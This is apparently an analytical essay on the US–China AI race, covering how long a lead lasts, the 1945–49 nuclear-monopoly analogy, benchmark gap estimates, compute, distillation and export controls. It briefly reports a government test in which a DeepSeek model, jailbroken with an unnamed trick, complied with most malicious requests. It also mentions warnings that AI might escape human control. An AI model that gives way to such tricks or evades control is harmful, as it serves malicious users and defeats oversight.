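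The value of such a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *t* months is a factor of 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of four months, a developer who is eight months ahead is two doublings ahead, or four times as high on that measure. If both developers keep improving at this pace, the leader stays eight months and a factor of four ahead.

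A lead in AI grows if the leader speeds up first. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, uses estimates that improvements in AI software currently double the effective amount of compute about every six months, and that automating the research could cut this to one or two months. If the leader automates its research and the follower reaches the same point eight months later, the leader will by then have 16 times the follower's effective compute with a two-month doubling time, or 256 times with a one-month doubling time. The follower is still eight months behind, but AI now improves much more in eight months than it did before.

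Copying works against this. If the follower can reproduce anything the leader has within three months, it can never be more than three months behind:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage if the follower stays 8 months behind | Leader's advantage if the follower copies within 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 4 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 months | 16 times | 2.8 times |
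| 1 month | 256 times | 8 times |

These factors measure capability rather than power, and nobody knows whether 16 times as much effective compute would make an army 16 times stronger or only slightly stronger.

So far China has copied quickly. Kahl calls its developers "fast followers". Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, argues in an essay for the Asia Society that American controls have not stopped them, since the gap between the two countries' best models shrank as the controls grew stricter. He also thinks software advantages are temporary by nature. Among users of Cursor, a programming tool, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. Soon after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which new tests suggested was about as good at cybersecurity.

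Anthropic replies that Chinese companies keep up largely by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, all of which governments and companies could do more to prevent. There is good evidence of the distillation. American security agencies said in September 2026 that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American frontier models, in millions of requests since late 2024. But the distillation shows how easily a lead can be lost as well as how it might be protected. The lead would be erased in a day if China stole the weights of a finished AGI, which Aschenbrenner himself thought possible in 2024 because American companies guarded their secrets so badly.

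Even advocates of the argument therefore hold that a lead will last only if AI research accelerates and the leader stops most of the copying.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also dominate without threatening anyone, by becoming much richer than all the others. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as speculative.

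In ordinary conditions, a larger economy does not pull further ahead just because it is larger. If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, the larger one stays the same multiple of the smaller. But once AI and robots can do all human work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce the output to add still more. Davidson thinks growth could then get faster as an economy gets larger. He uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant that is the same for every country. Under this equation, an economy that starts twice as large as another will be three times as large when the smaller one has grown by a third, and six times as large when the smaller one has grown by two-thirds.

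Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as if they were one economy. The United States produces about 25 percent of the world's output, so if all other countries traded with each other, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to win this way. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

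The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so he expects other countries to build many of the new machines. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales, which would make the country poorer for a while. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

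A reply on the forum LessWrong to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes this. It relies on an argument by Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that leaks and spying happen at a human pace. If one country progressed at 100 times the normal speed, its ideas would not reach rivals 100 times faster. The right-hand column of the table shows the same effect on a smaller scale, since a fixed delay of three months matters more as the doubling time falls. The argument is weaker for distillation, which is not limited to a human pace because software can send millions of requests to a rival's model.

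Sytsma's report is the most formal attempt to settle the matter. It models a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, in hardware and in income. The quality gap, Δx, is a logarithm, and each year it changes by

φ + λΔx + βΔz

Here φ is the leader's head start, which fades with time, Δz is the gap in how widely the two countries use AI, and β is how much a country learns from using it. The outcome depends mostly on λ. If λ is negative, the follower tends to catch up. If it is positive, the gap grows faster as it gets larger. Leaving the other terms aside, the gap halves in a little over two years when λ is −0.3 and doubles in about 17 months when λ is 0.5. Because the gap is measured on a logarithmic scale, doubling it turns a fourfold lead into a sixteenfold one.

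Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with random values for such parameters. In 20 to 24 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responded, the two economies tended back towards parity. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the leader pulled away slowly and was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. A longer head start made the gap more extreme but hardly changed how often it closed.

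These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λ evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The upper limit of 0.5 rests on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's gain from automated research survives copying, but people disagree about how much would survive. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it.

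Sytsma also tested what happened if the follower began to obstruct the leader, for example by limiting its access to chips and supplies, once the leader was five times richer. Where λ was negative, strong measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases. Where AI research fed on itself, they prevented it in only 12 percent. Even then, the leader took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and a rival with nuclear weapons might act sooner.

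### Whether the leader could act before its rival responded

AI could give a country a military advantage before it has much effect on the economy. Anthropic believes that a government could use a new model's abilities in the field "in weeks, not years", for example to choose targets, find flaws in software or coordinate swarms of drones. This is plausible for hacking, which needs little besides the model and a network connection.

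The argument is less plausible for the rest of an army. Graylin notes that a model can need more than 12 months to be approved for secret American military work, and cites reports that the United States planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 20 months old. At that rate, a rival eight months behind would have an equally good model before the American military had approved its own. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer such delays. If he is right, China could make better use of a short lead than the United States could, which supports Anthropic's fear of a Chinese lead but not its confidence in an American one.

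Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle, because a country that can destroy its rival's cities is hard to dominate, however advanced the rival's technology. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome this too. He argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

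Two guests of the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez consider such a strike a huge gamble. They accept that AI might make it more effective, and think hacking the networks that connect leaders to their weapons is the most promising method. But nobody can rehearse a first strike against the actual target, so the attacker could never be nearly certain of success. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads, so a strike that was 95 percent effective would still leave at least 30, enough to destroy many of the largest American cities.

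### What the nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 bought

The United States had a lead of the kind these writers describe when it was the only country with the atomic bomb, from July 16, 1945, until the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. That lead lasted about four years, and Anthropic hopes for one at most half as long.

Some well-known people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on a chapter of Bostrom's book, says that the mathematician John von Neumann advocated a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell sometimes supported one. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, under which an international agency would take control of atomic weapons and no country could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. Stalin saw that the United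 States and its allies would outvote him, and the plan collapsed.

The monopoly also did not keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. One reason is that the Americans had few bombs (about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948), and a crew needed roughly two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the country surrender.

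Bostrom's readers debated this case in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion led by KatjaGrace (2014). One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities at once and quickly built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The Harmon committee's estimate supports the second view. For most of its four years, the US nuclear monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

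The American nuclear monopoly probably had some value. The United States could send most of its soldiers home and still promise to defend Western Europe, and the Soviet Union did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied West Berlin for almost a year. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to avoid a war, having just lost about 27 million people in the last one.

Bostrom gives reasons to think AI could be different. Governments rarely risk everything they have for a chance at more, they worry about opposition at home, and in the 1940s a first strike would have meant killing millions of people. A country that could use AI to disarm its rivals without killing anyone would have much less reason to hold back. This explains why a government might use an overwhelming advantage, but it doesn't explain how the government would gain that advantage.

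The best reply to the nuclear comparison is that having atomic weapons did not speed up American scientists' research, so Soviet scientists, with help from spies, could catch up at the usual pace. But AI that could do research would speed up work on chips, weapons and AI itself, and the leader could move further ahead while its rival was still trying to copy the previous step. No earlier technology has done this, so neither the nuclear monopoly nor the Gulf War can show whether AI will. That depends on how sharply AI research accelerates and for how long. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a similar position in the reading group. He agreed that a very fast change in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world, but without one he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

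### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Until now, dictators have needed many people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and those people could refuse. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both fear that AI will remove this limit. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police and soldiers that obey one leader perfectly, so that no coup or revolt could succeed and a dictatorship could become permanent. Anthropic points to Xinjiang in China, where the state already uses facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to control ethnic minorities. Aschenbrenner favours democracies partly because he is unsure what the right values are and so prefers political systems that can correct their mistakes.

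Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are more careless. Only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation by 2025. In American government tests, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Developers could improve on these results in later models, but the difference in political systems is more lasting.

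Bauschard finds a contradiction in how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this case. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, partly because China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. He also warned there that AI might escape human control. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect systems that powerful to keep obeying a government. The criticism is not entirely fair, because Amodei argued that a Chinese lead would be dangerous whether or not the developers kept control. But the question is a good one to ask about the American side, because an American lead would not be safe either if nobody could control the most powerful systems.

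An American lead might not stay in democratic hands either. Davidson considers whether a small group could seize power in the United States by using obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Not needing human enforcers would help such a group just as it would help the Chinese Communist Party. China has fewer safeguards, however, since its leaders face neither competitive elections nor independent courts. The premise therefore holds up fairly well as a comparison of how each government could use AI on its own people. It is weaker as a prediction about conquest, and Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the party intends.

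Many Chinese commentators see American dominance in AI as the danger. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, who said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and accused the United States of militarising the technology.

### Whether staying ahead should come first

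People who accept the argument up to this point still draw different conclusions from it. Bessent says that the United States cannot pause because China won't, and Trump opposes a slowdown for much the same reason. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to win, but largely so that it has time to be careful. He reasons that a two-year lead would let it stop for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safe, while a two-month lead would leave it no time to spare. Anthropic similarly argues that developers in a close race will feel pressure to skip safety measures. Both value a lead partly because it gives a country time to work on safety, a benefit the country loses if it never slows down.

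A large lead could also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that if China believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. The more decisive the Chinese government expects AI to be, the more reason it has to act early. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but deterrence is more likely to work if China can see that it would survive such an advantage.

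Frelinger and Mueller make a related argument in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (2026), another RAND paper. They think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country with AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious risk to American security. The race is dangerous whether or not the belief is correct, because governments act on what they expect. They propose instead to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, an idea they take from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to attack to prevent one, and could put more effort into the contests in which Kahl thinks it is already behind.

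## How far ahead the United States is

In late 2026 the best American AI models are about six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Estimates range from almost nothing to most of a year, largely because researchers measure different things. The United States has a much larger lead in computing power and private investment, while China generates more electricity and installs far more robots.

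### The gap between the best models

The best-known small estimate comes from the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report says that the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 and that the gap had "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 39 points ahead of Dola-Seed 2.0, a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In May 2023 the American lead was more than 300 points. On the chess scale, a lead of 300 points means winning about 85 percent of the time, and a lead of 39 points means winning about 56 percent of the time.

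The research group Epoch AI measures the gap in time instead. It combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level. Since 2023 Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, though Stanford HAI believes the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. Epoch's latest comparison puts GLM 5.3, from the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware.

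The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, runs its own tests and treats the models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then measures a Chinese model's lag by how long ago American models of similar ability were released. In April, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. This means GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. The gap was smaller for the next Chinese model, released in June, which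 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which many people took as proof that China had caught up. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests published by Moonshot and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the US lead from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

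A week after K3's release, British and American government testers published much less flattering results on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks that involved attacking known flaws in the software inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best American models managed it on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Hacking is one of the few fields in which Jason Furman thought the second-best model might not be good enough.

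### Why the estimates disagree

The 2.7 percent gap has little meaning as a percentage, because Arena ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, no model's chance of winning would change, but the American lead would fall to 1.6 percent. The gap in points is more useful. Stanford HAI lists Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 22 points of one another, so the best Chinese model was only 17 points behind the fourth American company. Voters can also miss differences that matter in harder work, since two models may answer an everyday question equally well although only one can complete a long programming project.

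Other estimates also give the gap as a percentage, which nobody can convert into months without knowing how fast scores were rising. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the year before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent. These numbers suggest that Chinese models were improving relative to American ones on the tests in question.

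Chinese models also come closer to American ones on public tests than on private ones. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on those CAISI chose. In PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On GPQA-Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, they scored 90 and 96 percent. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

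One explanation is that developers train on the public questions, by accident or on purpose, or tune their models to do well on familiar kinds of test. Some of the contrast between public and private tests may also come from the private ones being harder. In CAISI's public mathematics tests, both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored at least 96 percent, which leaves little room for a difference between them.

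The testing firm Artificial Analysis switched to harder, unseen questions in the autumn of 2026, and the American lead on its index grew. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, Kimi K3 had ranked third on the older version of the index. The lead grew partly because the questions changed and partly because American models improved, so its growth is not good evidence that Chinese development slowed.

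All these comparisons leave out some unreleased models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that this adds about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Adding this to Epoch's average of seven months gives a lead of about nine months. The two-month adjustment is a personal estimate, and unreleased Chinese models could make it smaller.

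A lag in months also measures only past progress. Even if a Chinese model matches an American model from seven months ago, China could take longer than seven months to match today's best American model if American companies have just made an unusually large advance. It could take less time if Chinese companies can copy that advance.

### Chips and computing power

Dan Wang, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution who writes about China, estimated in The Freedom Frequency in November 2026 that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. This agrees with Epoch's estimate, reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, that the United States received about 72 percent of the computing power in AI chips supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 percent. The American share rose from 60–63 percent a year in 2022–24 to 78 percent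 in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but its chips were much weaker on average.

The compute gap between the leading AI companies is wider than the gap between the two countries. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. National totals include chips that belong to many other companies, so this estimate and the national one can both be right.

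Individual data centers differ just as much. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

China cannot yet make up the difference with its own chips. IFP estimates Huawei's output in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent of all American production, which it puts at the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. Anthropic cites a higher figure, 4 percent, but as a share of Nvidia's output alone. David Feith, who reports IFP's figures in a Hudson Institute publication, adds that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

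China's chip factories are a large part of the problem. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that only 26 percent of the 7-nanometre chips made by SMIC, China's main chip foundry, work properly. The figure for its Taiwanese rival TSMC is 90 percent. Heffernan also reports that Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to competing. Both forecasts can be right, because Huawei's chips could improve every year and still be too far behind Nvidia's to compete.

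### Money, researchers and electricity

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Stanford figures in The Next Web (2026). The true ratio is probably smaller, because Chinese governments also invest through state "guidance funds", according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* But the gap is also large in company spending and revenue. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

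Which country leads in talent depends on whether one counts researchers by where they come from or where they work. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many of them work in the United States, where they made up 35.7 percent of the top researchers in 2025. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later, according to a study Qian cites. American companies pay about eight times as much and can offer far more compute for experiments. However, the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to The Next Web.

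China is clearly ahead in electricity. It generates about twice as much as the United States, and since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with about 200 in the United States. Wang counts 39 nuclear plants under construction in China and none in America. Heffernan thinks energy will therefore decide the contest, and cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

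Qian doubts that electricity gives China much of an advantage in AI, because industry uses almost two-thirds of the country's electricity and spare power is useless without chips. Heffernan's own figures support Qian. He estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2026. For now, power matters more as a limit on American growth than as a source of Chinese growth. If American companies could not connect their new chips to the grid, the gap in usable compute would shrink even if China built nothing.

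### Adoption, robots and open-weight models

There are fewer good comparisons of how much the two countries use AI. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users. But ChatGPT's users are all over the world, so these figures don't compare use in the two countries. Wang thinks China is making a more coordinated effort to spread AI through its economy, and cites a Stanford survey in which 84 percent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Optimism may make people more willing to use AI, but it doesn't show how much they use it.

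China's lead in robots is easier to measure. Its factories installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as American factories. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI, so the figure is a better measure of automation than of AI. But China does have many more machines that better AI could eventually control.

China also leads in open-weight models. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable in the world when it came out. Chinese models have become popular with American companies, mainly because they are cheap. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $48.99, Kimi K3 $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max $4.08. OpenAI's budget model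 was nearly as cheap as Qwen, at $4.35. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, and a San Francisco start-up called Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to one. Polsia's founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

Downloads are a poor measure of this kind of success. A company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers, and the model's developer may earn nothing from them.

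### Whether export controls widen the gap

The American share of new AI computing power has grown while the controls have been in force, but this doesn't prove that the controls caused the growth, since American companies also had much more money to spend. Better evidence comes from Chinese companies that wanted more chips and could not get them. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers to Kimi because it lacked the compute to serve them, according to Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*. The newsletter also cites a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents, which found over $3.2 billion of planned computing projects that called for restricted Nvidia chips. Some of these projects may never be built, but their planners evidently did not consider Chinese chips an adequate replacement.

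IFP calculated in December 2025 that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would shrink the American advantage in compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending mostly on how many chips China bought. Even the upper end is far below IFP's estimate of 16 times for the leading developers.

The controls have also encouraged China to replace American chips. Chinese regulators have told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. China has made real progress in memory chips and in connecting many weaker chips into one system. Epoch AI found that Huawei's connecting technology had less than half the capacity of Nvidia's but was catching up.

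China would probably have made this effort without the controls, though more slowly. Its government was already worried about high-end chips in 2017, and it now discourages companies from buying even the American chips they are allowed to have. So far the controls have slowed China's access to compute more than they have helped it build an alternative, though that could change if Chinese factories solved their manufacturing problems.

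Their effect on models may also take years to appear. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which used about 100,000 chips, and could perhaps keep up as these grow to 300,000 or 500,000. If current trends continue, training a single frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030. A country with a small total supply can put most of it into one project only temporarily.

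Tom's Hardware reports that the US lead in models could grow to nine months as the United States cuts off China's access to rented chips and distillation. It adds that Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because of the chip shortage. The rental rule took effect only in November, so it cannot explain the results of models released before then.

### How much distillation narrows it

ChinaTalk describes the most detailed estimate of how much China gains from distillation, which IFP made. If AI improves with compute as it has in the past, a 16-fold advantage in compute should put American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that China makes up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan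 Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

IFP's figures also give a rough idea of how much chips add to the American lead. A 16-fold advantage in compute is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three months. By this rule, a 6.7-fold advantage would add about nine months before any distillation, and a 1.2-fold advantage would add less than one month.

Distillation should help followers. American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and learns from the ones that work. A follower can skip much of this search by training on the finished solutions. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies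 had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

But DeepSeek's experiment shows only that a small model can learn quickly from a much better one, not that a large model near the frontier would gain six months in the same way. IFP based its estimate partly on such experiments. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert argues that most distillation is fairly harmless processing of existing data, and that the operations Anthropic had described by then probably had very mixed effects. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies also save money by waiting for specialised training data to get cheaper and by using methods that American companies have already proved. Some of the 6.5 months may come from these practices, which better defences against distillation would not stop.

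New defences will soon test these estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the gap should grow towards a year as Chinese companies run out of recent American answers to train on. If it stays near seven months, distillation mattered less than IFP thought, or Chinese companies found other ways to get the data. Resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and users can still see a programming model's actions when its reasoning is hidden.

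### Who leads on what

| Measure | Leader | Size of the lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, many tests combined | United States | 7 months on average since 2023; 6–7 months in the latest comparison | Epoch AI; Tom's Hardware |
| Best models, US government tests | United States | About 8 months in April 2026 and 6 in June | CAISI |
| Answers that people prefer | United States | 39 Arena points, or 2.7%, in March 2026 | Stanford HAI |
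| Open-weight models | China | Probably the best model in June 2026; no reliable figure for the margin | CAISI |
| Compute, whole country | United States | About 7 times | The Freedom Frequency |
| Compute, top developers | United States | About 16 times | ChinaTalk, citing IFP |
| Largest data centres | United States | About 14 times (Colossus 2 against Horinger) | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| AI chip production | United States | Huawei makes 1–2% of the American total in 2026 | Feith, citing IFP |
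| Private investment | United States | 23 times in 2025, not counting Chinese state funds | The Next Web |
| Top researchers | United States by workplace, China by origin | More than half are of Chinese origin | Hindustan Times; Qian |
| Electricity | China | About twice the output; about 10 times the capacity added since 2020 | Qian; The Freedom Frequency |
| New industrial robots | China | About 9 times | The Next Web |

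## Whether inventing a technology or spreading it makes a country powerful

The United States leads in AI models and chips, while China leads in robots and electricity. Which lead matters more depends on how a new technology makes a country powerful. Scholars have two main explanations, and people who compare AI with railroads, aircraft or electricity usually assume one of them is right.

The historian Paul Kennedy made the best-known version of the general claim in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He argued that differences in countries' rates of growth and technological change shift the economic balance between them, and that the political and military balance gradually follows. Put simply, great powers rise by mastering the key technologies of their day. But a country could master a technology by inventing it, dominating the industry that makes it, or using it widely.

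### The two theories

According to leading-sector theory, the traditional answer, a country becomes powerful by dominating invention in a "leading sector", a new, fast-growing industry such as cotton in the late 18th century or chemicals in the late 19th. The theory builds on the economist Raymond Vernon's account of how companies profit from new products. A company invents something, sells it at home and then exports it. With no competitors at first, it can charge high prices, but the extra profit disappears once foreign companies learn to make the product. If countries work the same way, the one that dominates invention in a leading sector earns monopoly profits for a short time and becomes the world's leading economy.

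Jeffrey Ding, now a political scientist at George Washington University, proposed a different explanation in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021). He argued that the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, which keep improving, have uses throughout the economy and lead to further inventions in the industries that adopt them. No country can keep all the inventions in such a technology to itself, so the advantage goes to the country that spreads it most widely, a process called diffusion.

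New technologies spread slowly. Engineers built the first dynamo practical for industry in the 1870s, but electricity did little to raise overall productivity until about five decades later. Most factories had a single steam engine or water wheel that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. To get the full benefit of electricity, their owners had to give each machine its own motor, which meant waiting for suitable machines and cheap power.

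Ding thinks this work requires many ordinary engineers, who fit a technology to particular factories, keep it running and carry methods from one industry to another. A country with brilliant scientists but few such engineers may invent a technology and still gain less from it than its rivals do.

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When a technology adds most to growth | Early, while the industry is new | Decades later, when many industries use it |
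| Where a country's advantage comes from | Inventing first and selling to the world | Using the technology more widely than rivals |
| Where growth appears | In a few new industries | Across many industries |
| Whom a country most needs | Top scientists and research laboratories | A broad base of engineers |

Ding compared these predictions with what happened in three periods of rapid technological change.

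### Britain and Cort's iron

In the 1780s the English ironmaster Henry Cort developed puddling, a way of turning brittle pig iron into wrought iron by stirring it in a furnace. Puddling made strong, workable iron cheap, and supporters of both theories consider it a major invention. Leading-sector theory implies that Britain should have benefited soon afterwards by exporting iron or cotton goods, the products of the two famous new industries.

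The timing does not fit. Ding's doctoral thesis, which has the same title, cites estimates that British industrial growth sped up mainly after 1815, from 2 percent a year to a peak of 3.8 percent by 1825. Cotton's growth had been slowing since the 1780s. Cotton was a major export, but it accounted for only 8 percent of the growth in Britain's national income between 1800 and 1860. Iron earned less abroad, and its share of manufacturing exports fell from 11 percent in the mid-1790s to 2 percent twenty years later.

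Cort's process had its main effect inside Britain, after a delay. Engineers used the cheap iron to build machines, including machines for making other machines. Their tools for cutting metal precisely were still fairly crude in 1815 but improved greatly over the next two decades, and iron machinery spread through many industries. Steam power, which many people consider the technology of the age, spread more slowly. Manchester had only about 32 steam engines in 1800, twenty-five years after James Watt's version came into use.

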